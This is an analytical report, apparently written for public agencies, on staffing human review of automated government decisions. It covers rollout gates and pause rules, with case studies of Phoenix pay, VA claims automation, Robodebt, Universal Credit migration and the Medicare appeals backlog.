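Productivity had fallen, largely because many experienced advisers did not move to Miramichi and their replacements lacked training. By July 2015 the department in charge knew it had already given its advisers 23,000 more files than they could handle. It still sent the centre the remaining 92,000 files, without hiring more advisers or lowering its expectations. At 150 files per adviser, handling all 184,000 would have required about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government had eliminated. Most of the C$70 million a year the government expected to save depended on eliminating those positions.

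Outstanding pay requests had already risen from about 42,000 in January 2015 to 96,000 a year later, just before the software launched, and they reached 494,500 in June 2017. By then, employees waited more than three months on average for a change that should have taken about 30 days. The department's count was lower because it left out some requests, including possible duplicates. An adviser still had to open a duplicate to close it, so a load forecast should include possible duplicates.

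There were too few advisers, and they also had to do by hand some of the work that the plan had assigned to software. To save money and time, the executives in charge had removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. After the launch, the department found that entering certain data during pay calculations caused errors, so it shut advisers out of parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days. These problems raised the hours per case in the staffing formula and reduced the productive hours.

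The Auditor General concluded that the executives should have checked whether advisers could handle 200 files each on the old system before assuming that Phoenix would double that number. An agency planning a review team can make a similar check by timing how long its current staff, including new recruits, take to review cases.

Hiring more staff after the launch did not fix the problems quickly. The department later reported, in remarks on openparliament.ca, that it had added 680 staff, more than doubling the number it had at launch. In 2023 it set a target of clearing every pay transaction at least a year old by March 2026. According to an audit described by the Lethbridge Herald (2026), the department's internal reports through September 2025 indicated that it would miss the target.

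### Checking before and reviewing after

An agency can count its reviewers per automated decision or per challenge, and the two ratios are easy to confuse. The fictional agency has 61 reviewers, or one for every 164 decisions it issues in a week, but they see only the 435 decisions that people contest. If they checked all 10,000 decisions before they took effect, they would have less than eight minutes for each and no time to review challenges.

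If the challenge rate doubles while the numbers of decisions and reviewers stay the same, each reviewer has twice as many challenges to decide, but the ratio of reviewers to decisions does not change. An agency that publishes only that ratio can therefore appear as well staffed as before while its reviewers are overwhelmed.

Neither ratio guarantees that anyone examines a file properly. Suppose the agency assigns 20 people to check its 10,000 weekly decisions. It could truthfully say that a human approves every one, but at 85 per cent utilisation each check would get about two and a half minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, those 20 people can handle only 2,550 decisions a week. The agency can meet any ratio by checking faster unless it has to spend a minimum time on each case. A ten-minute minimum would require it to hire 58 more checkers or issue fewer decisions.

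VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a senior employee at VA's Philadelphia regional office whose job was to give disability decisions a last check before they took effect. The case involves human review of decisions made by people, not automated ones. The employee authorised about 85,300 claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, around 19 times the national average for the position, and spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues elsewhere.

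The inspector general's team examined 32 of the decisions the employee authorised in the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27. It estimated that 84 per cent of all 15,600 authorisations in those six months contained an error. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Some of the errors were procedural and did not affect anyone's benefits, but others led to improper payments estimated at US$2.2 million or more. The team thought some errors had probably occurred because the employee did not open the necessary documents.

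Managers knew how many authorizations the employee was completing. In October 2023 a district director told the Philadelphia office that it was "not physically possible to do that many authorizations" and do the job properly. The office's head replied that the employee mostly handled simple claims, which a supervisor had already screened for certain errors. That could justify a somewhat faster pace. The employee also accounted for more than 35 per cent of the office's target for completed claims, and that target counted towards the head's performance assessment.

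The office then limited the employee to eight to ten authorisations an hour, which still allowed only six to eight minutes per claim. The employee sometimes exceeded this limit, and nobody checked whether the employee was opening the documents. VA's ordinary quality checks missed the problem because they generally covered three cases a month for each senior employee, however many that person had authorised. The employee passed these checks every year, although they covered less than 1 per cent of the employee's work.

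The agency can set a useful minimum review time by timing careful checks of different kinds of case. It can then use its computer records to see whether reviewers opened the evidence, and recheck a fixed percentage of each reviewer's files, so that the fastest reviewers are checked most often. Time alone will not make reviewers notice the software's mistakes, but they have little chance of noticing them if they have not opened the evidence.

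### Automation and errors in veterans' claims

VA's disability programme shows how hard it can be to tell whether staff have enough time to check what software has prepared. In December 2021 VA introduced a tool now called Automated Decision Support. It collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for relevant terms and measurements, and writes a summary. It also assesses whether the claim is ready to decide and can order a medical examination if evidence is missing. A VA employee then decides how severe the condition is and whether military service caused it.

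The Utah news outlet KSL reported that by April 2026 the tool was handling up to 50,000 claims a month, and that VA planned to apply it to 90 per cent of all claims by the end of 2027. It could save considerable time. Paul Shute, who used to run benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence accounted for most of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was comparatively quick.

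Even with the summary, however, VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) notes that staff must still search for and review the relevant evidence themselves. Its review of 60 high blood pressure claims found that inaccurate summaries had contributed to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of them. VA says it now updates the tool every six to eight weeks, so that result may not apply to the current version.

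VA may have fewer people to do this work. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said at a House hearing in July 2026 that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports her figure and a VA official's assurance that a trained employee decides every claim. Both can be true. Budzinski is a critic, however, and nobody can turn her figure into a ratio without the total number of examiners. The volume of work has grown, with VA processing a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). If Budzinski is right, each remaining examiner has less time per claim, except where the tool makes up the difference.

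VA argues that its decisions have become faster and better. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports testimony that the average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026, and that accuracy had passed 94 per cent, its highest level in two years. The 94 per cent figure measures accuracy for each issue, such as one medical condition. Accuracy was 83.31 per cent for whole claims, which are counted as wrong if they contain a single mistake.

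The two figures are compatible. If a claim contains three issues and VA gets each one right 94 per cent of the time, it will get all three right about 83 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). VA prefers to measure accuracy by issue because this shows officials where the mistakes are, which is a fair reason to use it for improving training. Accuracy by claim is more useful for planning review capacity, because a veteran still has something to contest when VA gets one issue out of three wrong.

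Results from higher-level reviews look worse. A student journalism investigation published by KSL found, using VA data, that errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal 2021, just before VA introduced the tool, to more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. The share of decisions that reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23 to 35 per cent. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. In one 2025 case, an appeals judge found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records, and sent his asthma claim back because VA had not arranged an examination.

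VA's press secretary said there was no evidence that the tool caused errors. He attributed the increase to a fourfold rise since 2020 in denials that veterans took to higher-level review. Hennings, using VA reports, puts the number of reviews at 115,835 for fiscal 2021 and 283,975 for fiscal 2025. More reviews expose more errors even if the quality of decisions stays the same.

That explanation accounts for much of the increase but not all of it, because more reviews cannot by themselves raise the share that reviewers send back. That share rose from 23 to 35 per cent, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the roughly fivefold rise in errors. The remaining factor of a little over three could come from the larger number of reviews, perhaps along with more errors in each.

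The tool is only one possible cause of that higher share. The PACT Act, passed in August 2022, extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances and made some claims harder to decide. Veterans may have become better at choosing which decisions to contest, or reviewers may have become stricter. VA's statistics do not separate software errors from human ones, and they cover only decisions that veterans contest. VA could help narrow down the cause by publishing the share sent back separately for claims the tool prepared and claims about the same conditions prepared without it.

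Some of the pressure on VA has moved from initial claims to reviews. In April 2026, VA announced that its backlog of initial claims had fallen below 100,000 for the first time since 2020. In August, *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reported that the number of pending higher-level reviews had doubled since January 2025. Reviewers had not necessarily fallen behind, since VA completed 97.8 per cent of these reviews within its 125-day target in fiscal 2025, up from 72.3 per cent the year before. But if reviewers send back 35 per cent of a caseload as large as that year's, VA will need staff to reopen about 99,000 claims, whether software or people made the mistakes.

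## Raising the volume of decisions in stages

An agency may not be able to hire every reviewer it needs before launch. It can then turn the staffing formula round and work out how many decisions its present team can support:

volume ceiling = reviewers × productive hours a week × planned utilisation ÷ (hours per review × challenge rate).

Suppose the fictional agency has 40 reviewers instead of 61. If each has 25 productive hours a week and spends 85 per cent of them on reviews, together they can complete 283 three-hour reviews a week. People contest 4.35 per cent of decisions, so the reviewers can handle the challenges from about 6,500 decisions a week. If the agency issues 10,000 anyway, 435 challenges arrive each week, and the reviewers can decide only 333 even if they spend every productive hour on reviews. The backlog grows by about 100 a week and passes 5,000 within a year.

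The ceiling drops from 6,500 decisions to about 5,300 once the agency counts the two hours it spends correcting each overturned decision. If chatbots raised the challenge rate to 7.95 per cent, as in the earlier scenario, the ceiling would drop from 6,500 to about 3,600. The staff who handle calls and other contacts can also limit the number of decisions. Ten thousand decisions bring about 2,260 contacts a week, so an agency whose staff can take only 1,000 has to stop at about 4,400 decisions, however many reviewers it has.

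Before launch these rates are estimates, which is a good reason to start well below the ceiling.

### Writing a gate

To raise its volume in stages, an agency sets a weekly number of decisions, then waits until people have had time to contest them and reviewers have had time to answer. It measures the challenges, waiting times and errors, and compares them with criteria it wrote before the stage began. Then it raises the volume, holds it or cuts it.

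The table gives possible gates for the agency's 40 reviewers after a stage at 4,000 decisions a week. The agency raises the volume to 6,500 only if all three results allow it, and cuts the volume if any result falls in the last column.

| Measured at 4,000 decisions a week | Raise to 6,500 | Hold at 4,000 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that people contest | Up to 4.35% | 4.35% to 7% | Over 7% |
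| Reviews finished within four weeks | 90% or more | 75% to 90% | Under 75% |
| Wrong decisions in a random recheck | Up to 5% | 5% to 8% | Over 8% |

The limits in the first row come from the ceiling of 283 challenges, which is 4.35 per cent of 6,500 decisions and about 7 per cent of 4,000. The limits in the other rows are policy choices. If people challenge 6 per cent of the 4,000 decisions, the team can handle the resulting 240 challenges, but at the same rate 6,500 decisions would bring 390 challenges and require 55 reviewers. The agency can hold the volume at 4,000 while it recruits them.

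Short waits at the present volume are weak evidence that waits will stay short at a higher one. At 4,000 decisions a week, the 40 reviewers are busy about half the time, and almost nobody waits. At 8,000, they would receive 348 challenges a week, more than they could decide even if they took no breaks between files. A manager who doubled the volume because the queue was empty would create a backlog that kept growing.

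### How long a stage has to last

A stage has to last longer than the time people take to challenge a decision plus the time reviewers take to rule on the challenge. In the running example, the last challenges to decisions from the first four weeks arrive by week 12. If a review takes up to four weeks, the agency has the full results for those decisions by week 16.

The next table shows what happens if the agency raises the volume every four weeks instead.

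| Weeks | Decisions a week | Challenges a week | Reviewers' time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2,000 | 17 | 5% |
| 5–8 | 4,000 | 78 | 23% |
| 9–12 | 10,000 | 200 | 60% |
| 13–16 | 10,000 | 357 | 107% |
| 17–20 | 10,000 | 435 | 131% |

In week 12, the agency has been running at full volume for a month, and its reviewers still have two-fifths of their time free. But it has received only a fifth of the challenges that the month's 40,000 decisions will produce. Reviewers become overloaded the following month, when cutting the number of decisions can no longer prevent most of those challenges.

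Some schemes set no deadline for challenges, so the agency cannot wait for all of them before moving to the next stage. It can instead wait until few new challenges to the earliest decisions are arriving, and keep tracking challenges to those decisions afterwards.

A stage also has to include enough decisions to estimate the challenge rate well. If people contest 43 of 1,000 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 6 per cent, so the ceiling for 40 reviewers could be anywhere from about 4,700 to 9,400 decisions. Running the stage for four weeks at 2,000 decisions a week would narrow the ceiling to between about 5,900 and 7,300.

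Many pilots test accuracy, which is a poor guide to review load. Officials can run the software on old files and compare its answers with those of experienced staff, without sending anyone a decision to contest. Such a test can estimate the error rate, *e*, but not the rate at which people contest right decisions, *r*, and challenges to right decisions make up two-thirds of the total in the example. Even if the software made no mistakes, a 3 per cent challenge rate on 10,000 decisions a week would produce 300 challenges, slightly more than the 40 reviewers can comfortably handle.

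### Robodebt's stages

Robodebt did have a pilot and a gradual start. The dates and volumes come from Glenn.

| Start | Scale | How people gave their side |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (pilot in two phases) | 2,600 people | By phone, to staff |
| July 2015 | 100,000 cases | By phone, to compliance officers |
| July 2016 | About 1,000 cases | Mainly through the website |
| September 2016 | About 783,000 interventions planned for 2016–17 | Mainly through the website |

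The pilot tested a new letter, people's willingness to accept the tax office's figures, and whether to calculate a debt before or after speaking to the person. About 70 per cent of cases ended in a debt, which averaged A$2,546. Forty-five people appealed. The department put the appeal rate at 2 per cent and considered it lower than normal.

Nine of the 45 appellants withdrew after staff explained the decision. By the pilot's final report, dated 25 August 2015, review officers had decided eight appeals and changed the decision in seven. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable overturn rate, and most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations. About 28 appeals were apparently still open, so the department could not yet know how long reviews would take or how many decisions they would change. The 100,000-case stage had begun almost eight weeks before the report. The department had analysed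 the pilot before seeking government approval, so officials may have relied on earlier results.

The 100,000-case stage was large enough to measure demand, but the service it tested differed from the one used later. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. People later had to enter the figures themselves on the website. The earlier cases were also generally higher-risk than those that followed, so the final rollout may have included more discrepancies with an innocent explanation. Glenn thought the project team had failed to recognise the importance of both differences.

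That left the limited release of July 2016 as the only test of the online system before full rollout. The department had planned the full launch for 1 July but postponed it until September. We can only infer what it could have learned in the meantime. People had 21 days to respond to the first letter and could ask for more time, so many debts would not have existed until late July or August. Ms D's case took ten weeks from the first letter to the review officer's decision. At that pace, someone who received a letter on 1 July would have had a review decision on 9 September, around the time the full rollout began.

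The numbers were also small. At the pilot's 2 per cent appeal rate, 1,000 cases would produce about 20 appeals, but chance alone could easily make that 12 or 29. Across the 783,000 interventions the department planned for the year, those rates would produce about 9,400 and 22,700 appeals respectively. Sending 1,000 letters also could not show how the phone lines would cope with hundreds of thousands.

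However, if the department had followed up closely, the limited release was big enough to have shown that people misunderstood the letters and the website. When the department redesigned the system in February 2017, its team tested the changes with 26 users and analysed feedback from help desk staff. Glenn found the new version easier to use. Testing with a few dozen people can reveal a confusing question, but measuring the review load takes thousands of cases and several months.

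If the gate had also included a check of tribunal decisions, the officials deciding whether to expand in 2017 would have had to consider the rulings against averaging.

### Evaluating before expanding

Glenn recommended that the department evaluate the system comprehensively before expanding it further, reconsider how to avoid collecting too much from people, and make any further rollout incremental. He wrote that agencies launching large digital schemes might need to hire more staff or set a timetable that was realistic for the staff they had.

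Michael Manthorpe (2019), by then Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded in the implementation report *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* that the department had followed this recommendation. The share of debts that the department reduced or cancelled after people provided more information had halved.

| | July 2016 to April 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews started | 225,588 | 673,524 |
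| Reviews started per month | About 22,600 | About 42,100 |
| Debts raised | 139,613 | 211,347 |
| Debts reduced or cancelled | 22,666 (16%) | 16,448 (8%) |

Manthorpe credited the fall partly to a more incremental rollout, but his figures show that the department started almost twice as many reviews a month in the later period. It moved more slowly in processing people who had not contacted it. It set them aside until early 2018 while it concentrated on those who had, then began to process them in February 2018 and reached 8,000 a week from May.

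This order probably lowered the percentage by itself. People who respond early have already given their information when the department calculates the debt, so they have less to correct afterwards. People who don't respond are more likely to receive a debt based on averaging and to object later. The number of reduced debts did start to rise after February 2018.

The department changed several other things at the same time. It filtered out 51,000 cases in which people had several kinds of income, and it required staff to try phoning at least twice before raising a debt against someone who had not replied. It also took on 500 extra staff in September 2017 and another 1,000 in early 2018. By the second half of 2018, callers to the compliance helpline waited about 50 seconds. Nobody can separate the effect of slower expansion from that of the 1,500 extra staff. Although a smaller share of debts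 was reduced, the rest were not necessarily correct.

Complaints to the Ombudsman show the delay more clearly. They fell from a peak of 459 in January 2017, then rose again to 126 in October 2018, five months after the department increased its processing to 8,000 a week. A three-month stage would have ended before that second peak.

### The legal limit on moving people to Universal Credit

The British government set a legal limit on the first stage of moving people to Universal Credit, which was replacing six older benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to send each household still receiving an older benefit a notice giving it three months to claim Universal Credit, after which the old benefit would stop. A household that did nothing could lose its income, much as a person who did not answer a Robodebt letter could end up with a debt.

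In January 2019 Amber Rudd, the minister in charge, promised to move only 10,000 people to Universal Credit in a pilot and then return to Parliament for further powers. *The Universal Credit (Managed Migration Pilot and Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* barred the government from sending more notices once 10,000 of the people notified had been awarded it.

The limit applied to awards, so it did not count people who received a notice and never claimed, or those still within their three months. At the 21 per cent non-claim rate the department later recorded, 10,000 awards would follow about 12,700 notices, plus those sent to households still deciding. A gate meant to limit harm should count the notices or decisions an agency issues, because a count of successful outcomes leaves out the people most likely to be in trouble.

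The limit never took effect. The pandemic interrupted the pilot in March 2020, and the department resumed it in May 2022 with 500 people in Bolton and Medway. *The Universal Credit (Transitional Provisions) Amendment Regulations 2022* removed the limit from 25 July that year. The government said the limit no longer suited how it wanted to test the process and learn from the results.

The Social Security Advisory Committee, an independent body that examines draft benefit rules, objected to losing this check in a report that the Department for Work and Pensions (2022) published with the government's reply. The committee supported gradual testing and praised much of how the department managed it. Before each new phase, officials had to consider criteria such as whether they had enough staff. But they had not defined criteria for the steep increase in notices expected from late 2023, which the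 committee considered the programme's greatest risk. The department also kept its existing criteria secret, and the programme's board could not pause the rollout.

Experts in managing such projects had told the committee that fixed numerical targets could get in the way of learning, especially early on. They thought scrutiny was more useful when a project moved to a new phase than at a set date or number of cases. This is a reasonable argument against choosing 10,000 in advance, but an agency can still bind itself to a condition at the start of each phase. The committee proposed something close to that when it asked the department to publish its criteria and present its plans to a parliamentary committee before the steep increase.

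The department noted the recommendations and said it already had comprehensive oversight. In February 2024, the Child Poverty Action Group (2024) said the "readiness criteria" were still unpublished.

### Easy stages and full volume

The first 500 people in Bolton and Medway had a dozen case managers to support them, or one for every 42. The department later planned to send up to 91,000 notices a month. At the same ratio, each month's notices at that peak would have required about 2,200 case managers, and three months' worth could be open at once. The department did not intend to keep the ratio, and the committee asked it to monitor what happened to claimants as each case manager took on more people. When a member of the House of Lords asked how it would do so, Baroness Stedman-Scott (2022), a work and pensions minister, replied that the department was planning for the right number of people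 with the right skills, but she did not describe how it would track the ratio.

A pilot with more staff than usual can show whether a process works with that much help. To learn whether it will work at full volume, an agency needs to run at least one stage with the staffing it intends to use.

According to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), the department tested the process with 1,848 claimants in 2022 and had sent just under 4,000 notices by the time the national rollout began in April 2023. It sent another 342,580 over the following nine months, 99.9 per cent of the number it had planned. The legal limit would have been reached early in this period, when the advisory committee wanted Parliament to examine the process.

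The department met its target for notices, but one of its main assumptions was far off. It had expected 3 per cent of households not to claim. Of the 148,700 cases closed by December 2023, 21 per cent (31,500 households) had not claimed and had lost their old benefit. The closed cases made up fewer than half of the notices sent, because people had three months to respond, so the department was approaching its peak volume before it knew what had happened to most of the households it had notified.

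In November 2023 it revised its forecast to assume that 26 per cent of households receiving only tax credits, and 4 per cent of the others, would not claim. A gate based on the original forecast would have required it to hold the volume steady until it understood the difference.

Not all of these households lost money they were entitled to. Some households' circumstances may have changed, and others may have decided that claiming was not worth the trouble. But research with 30 claimants found that some thought the notice did not apply to them or expected the department to move them automatically. The department changed the notice and added a second reminder. The median household that did not claim had been receiving £3,200 a year in tax credits, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024).

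Officials were reassured by having received only 20 complaints about the process between April and December 2023, but the committee did not accept this as proof that the process was working well. The department would easily have passed a gate that measured only complaints.

The first households also differed from later ones. The Department for Work and Pensions began with people who received only tax credits, whose cases it expected to be fairly simple, before turning to people who were more likely to need help. Its *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2024) warned that households contacted so far might not be representative. Robodebt went in the other direction, from high-risk cases to lower-risk ones. Whichever order an agency chooses, a challenge rate measured on one group may not hold for the next, so the agency needs a new gate whenever the kind of case changes, even if the volume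 stays level. It can also let a simple group expand while it continues to test a harder one, an option the advisory committee mentioned.

The department made only 23 home visits to support harder cases between May and September 2023. It planned to have 33 visiting officers by June 2024 and 56 by December, but to send its last notices in September, before the full team was in place. If raising the volume depends on having extra staff, they have to be in place before the notices go out.

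### The cost of waiting

Going slowly can leave people without money they should receive. The government postponed until 2028 the move to Universal Credit for people on income-related Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work. The department estimated that 51 per cent of them would be better off on Universal Credit, by about £130 a month on average. They could move voluntarily, but would then give up protection against a lower payment. The Public Accounts Committee later noted that the government had brought the notices forward to the end of 2025. The postponement was meant to save nearly £1 billion rather than to improve safety, but a safety delay of the same length would have cost those people just as much.

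Agencies also lose savings while they wait. Suppose the fictional agency spends 16 weeks at 2,000 decisions a week and 16 weeks at 4,000 before reaching 6,500. Over those 32 weeks it issues 112,000 fewer decisions than if it had started at 6,500, or about 17 weeks' work at the full rate. If the decisions concern old debts, most of the money still comes in, about four months later. If they concern weekly payments, the delay can cause a lasting loss. A person owed an extra £30 a week goes without about £510 over 17 weeks unless the agency backdates the increase, and an agency overpaying someone by £30 a week loses the same amount unless it can recover the money.

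However, 5 per cent of those 112,000 decisions, or 5,600, would have been wrong, and about 3,900 of these errors would have gone unchallenged. Waiting gives the agency a chance to find and fix the cause of the errors before they multiply, though it does not correct the errors themselves. This is why the random recheck belongs in the gate alongside the challenge rate.

The agency can limit the harm from delay by staging only debts, refusals and cuts, and letting decisions that start or increase a payment go ahead sooner. People have less reason to contest these decisions, and delaying them does the most harm. The agency should still check a sample of them, because an overpayment can become a debt later. The National Audit Office reports that an estimated 80 per cent of tax credit claimants moving to Universal Credit still owed money from earlier overpayments.

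An agency that cannot wait at 6,500 decisions a week can hire reviewers sooner. With 61 reviewers, the fictional agency could make at most about 10,000 decisions a week if the challenge rate is really 4.35 per cent. It needs at least one full-length stage to confirm that rate.

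## Pausing automation when the backlog grows

A gate controls when an agency may raise its volume, but the challenge rate can jump, or reviewers can leave, after the agency reaches full volume. It therefore also needs a pause rule that defines what the agency measures, what level triggers a pause, who can order one, what stops, and when it starts again.

With 40 reviewers for 10,000 decisions a week, the fictional agency falls behind by about 102 challenges a week, because 435 arrive and it can decide only 333.

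### Measuring the wait

The number of challenges in the queue means little to a person waiting in it. The expected wait is more useful:

expected wait = backlog ÷ challenges decided a week.

A backlog of 2,000 cases takes 40 reviewers six weeks to clear and 61 reviewers slightly less than four. If ten of the 40 leave, a new challenger will wait eight weeks instead of six. A rule based on the raw count would not reflect the longer wait, because the backlog is the same size.

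The right limit depends on how waiting affects people. Eight weeks may be tolerable for someone who wants to build an extension, but not for someone whose only income has stopped, so an agency may need a different limit for each kind of decision. If the law sets a deadline for reviews, the limit should be shorter.

### Stopping before the limit

If the fictional agency limits the wait to eight weeks, it will reach that limit in week 26, with about 2,650 challenges waiting. Stopping new decisions then would be too late to keep the wait within the limit, because people would still be contesting earlier ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that every challenge arrives exactly six weeks after the decision. In the six weeks after the pause began, another 2,610 challenges would arrive and reviewers would decide 2,000, so the wait would peak at almost ten weeks.

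To stay within its limit, the agency has to pause in week 20, when the wait is only about six weeks.

| Week | What happens | Backlog | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The agency stops issuing decisions | 2,030 | 6 weeks |
| 26 | The last challenges to earlier decisions arrive | 2,640 | 8 weeks |
| 28 | The agency resumes, at 6,500 decisions a week | 1,980 | 6 weeks |
| 34 | The first challenges to the new decisions arrive | About 0 | None |

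The wait is about six weeks both when the agency has to stop and when it can start again. In week 20 another 2,610 challenges are on their way, and in week 28 there are none. The rule therefore needs to include them:

expected wait six weeks from now = (backlog + challenges still to come) ÷ challenges decided a week − 6.

The agency can estimate the challenges still to come by multiplying the decisions it issued in the last six weeks by the challenge rate. The formula gives about eight weeks in week 20 and zero in week 28. If the agency waited for an empty queue before resuming, its reviewers would have nothing to do for the next six weeks.

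The result depends heavily on how long people take to challenge a decision. In the earlier example, they did so gradually over twelve weeks. If they did the same here, challenges would drop to 348 a week in the first month of the pause, and the backlog would grow by only about 60. The agency could then pause much closer to its limit. It should therefore measure the delay in its own programme before it sets the trigger.

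It also has to resume at a volume its reviewers can support. If it went back to 10,000 decisions a week with the same 40 people, it would have to pause again about 26 weeks later.

### What stops, and who can stop it

The agency can slow automated decisions instead of stopping them. At about 7,660 decisions a week, challenges would arrive as fast as reviewers can decide them, and the backlog would stay level. At 4,000 a week, reviewers would clear an eight-week backlog in about 17 weeks, compared with eight weeks if the agency issued no decisions. The slower recovery lets the agency issue more decisions but is worse for the people already waiting.

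A pause, like a staged launch, should cover only debts, refusals and cuts. The agency should keep correcting mistakes during the pause. But it should stop sending the first letters that lead to debts, or it will have thousands of half-finished cases when it resumes.

An official who is judged on the savings from automation shouldn't be the one who decides when to pause it. An agency can avoid most of this conflict by making the pause automatic and requiring anyone who overrides it to sign and publish their reasons. The head of the review team will often see trouble first and needs some authority over the number of automated decisions.

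No agency is publicly known to have decided in advance what backlog or waiting time would lead it to pause automated decisions. The best evidence comes from a programme that badly needed such a rule but did not have one.

### The Medicare appeals backlog

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people, pays hospitals and other providers for treating patients. Around 2010 its managers expanded a trial in six states into a national programme of recovery audits. Private contractors re-examined claims that Medicare had already paid, and their fees depended on how much they recovered. The programme did not rely on AI, but it resembled automation in that it produced many more adverse decisions without a matching increase in the number of people who could review them.

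Providers could appeal a denied claim at four levels within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the number of appeals at each level.

| Level | Who decides | Legal time limit | Appeals, fiscal 2010 | Appeals, fiscal 2014 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor that processes claims | 60 days | 2,603,557 | 4,209,621 | 62% |
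| 2 | A second contractor | 60 days | 265,140 | 896,838 | 238% |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | 90 days | 41,733 | 432,534 | 936% |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 90 days | 1,264 | 4,636 | 267% |

First-level appeals grew by 62 per cent, but the judges' work grew more than tenfold, so a forecast of their work based on first-level appeals would have been far too low. The budget of the judges' office rose by 16 per cent over the same period. In 2015 Senator Ron Wyden said that about 60 hearing officers were available, the same number as in 2011, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Creating a More Efficient and Level Playing Field* (2016).

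The judges received 216,271 hospital appeals against recovery audits in fiscal 2014, up from 140 four years earlier. These appeals made up half of their new cases. HHS also cited other causes, including that providers had become more willing to appeal. The number of older people joining Medicare was growing too.

By July 2014, more than 800,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, and the judges could decide about 72,000 a year, according to *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (Tatel, 2016), a federal appeals court ruling on the delays. At that rate, a new appeal would have waited about eleven years. Decisions issued in February 2015 had been pending for an average of 572 days, but those appeals were filed when the queue was much shorter. Using that average to forecast the wait for a new appeal would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven.

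### Review stopped before the audits did

In December 2013, the chief administrative law judge told hospitals that her office had stopped assigning new appeals to judges and would not resume for at least two years. Judges kept working on the cases they had, but the office had paused the intake of new appeals while contractors were still issuing the denials that caused them.

Congress had separated the judges' office from the agency that runs Medicare to protect the judges' independence, so the people who managed the queue did not manage the audits. Independence is worth protecting, but a rule agreed in advance could have linked the number of audits to the judges' capacity without giving either office control over the other.

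New audits did stop two months later, in February 2014, but this was because the auditors' contracts were ending. Medicare officials told the auditors to stop requesting medical records so that they could finish their outstanding reviews. Disputes over the next contracts prolonged the pause. Separately, Medicare and then Congress barred most audits of short hospital stays that began between October 2013 and the end of 2015.

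Appeals to the judges still peaked in fiscal 2014, which ended seven months after the halt, and fell to 235,543 the next year. Some delay was inevitable, because a provider had 120 days to file a first appeal, 180 days to file a second and 60 days to go to a judge. The two contractors had a combined 120 days to make their decisions, so a denial could take 16 months to reach a judge even if everyone met the deadlines.

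The appeals that arrived in fiscal 2013 would have taken the judges about five years to decide. A pause rule based only on their queue would have taken effect far too late. To pause in time, an agency would have to count the original denials, or at least the first-level appeals, and estimate how many will reach the judges at the third level.

Stopping audits could not have cleared the backlog. Even the 235,543 appeals filed in fiscal 2015 were three times as many as the judges decided that year. GAO reported that the backlog was still growing, although a large settlement had temporarily reduced it.

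### The fight over reduction targets

The American Hospital Association and three hospital groups sued HHS in 2014. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty, to enforce the 90-day limit on judges' decisions. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because HHS and Congress were already working on the problem.

Tatel and his colleagues reversed that ruling in 2016. They held that the time limits were binding and that HHS had considerable freedom to reduce the audits. They thought HHS would probably have to reduce them drastically to comply unless Congress acted. They sent the case back to the trial judge and warned that an order would probably be necessary if nothing improved.

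In December 2016 the judge adopted the hospitals' proposed timetable, ordering HHS to cut the backlog by 30 per cent by the end of 2017, 60 per cent by the end of 2018 and 90 per cent by the end of 2019, and to eliminate it by the end of 2020. *American Hospital Association v. Sebelius* records that the hospitals had also wanted anyone who had waited over a year without a hearing to win automatically from January 2021. This penalty would have given HHS a strong reason to act early, but it would also have paid some claims that deserved to fail.

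HHS appealed, arguing that it could meet the targets only by settling huge numbers of claims without checking whether they were valid, which would break the law. In August 2017 the appeals court cancelled the order by two votes to one. Wilkins (2017), in *American Hospital Association v. Price*, wrote for the majority that a court could not order HHS to do something without first finding that it was possible. HHS would have to prove that meeting the targets was impossible, and the majority doubted that HHS had done all it could to limit the audits. But Wilkins accepted that limiting them might not be enough.

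The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought HHS had not come close to proving that the targets were impossible. She wrote that another round of litigation would punish hospitals waiting for money they needed.

Congress then funded the missing capacity, giving the judges' office US$182.3 million in March 2018, 70 per cent more than the year before. HHS forecast that it could clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used that forecast to set binding targets. It ordered HHS to reduce the backlog by 19 per cent by the end of fiscal 2019, 49 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2021, and to eliminate it by 2022. If the money ran out, HHS could ask the court to change the targets.

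The order came almost five years after the chief judge had stopped assigning appeals. It did not require HHS to issue fewer denials if it missed a target, and the judge who issued it declined to prescribe any method. Under a pause rule, the agency would instead choose the limit and the response before launch, while it could still match the volume of decisions to its budget.

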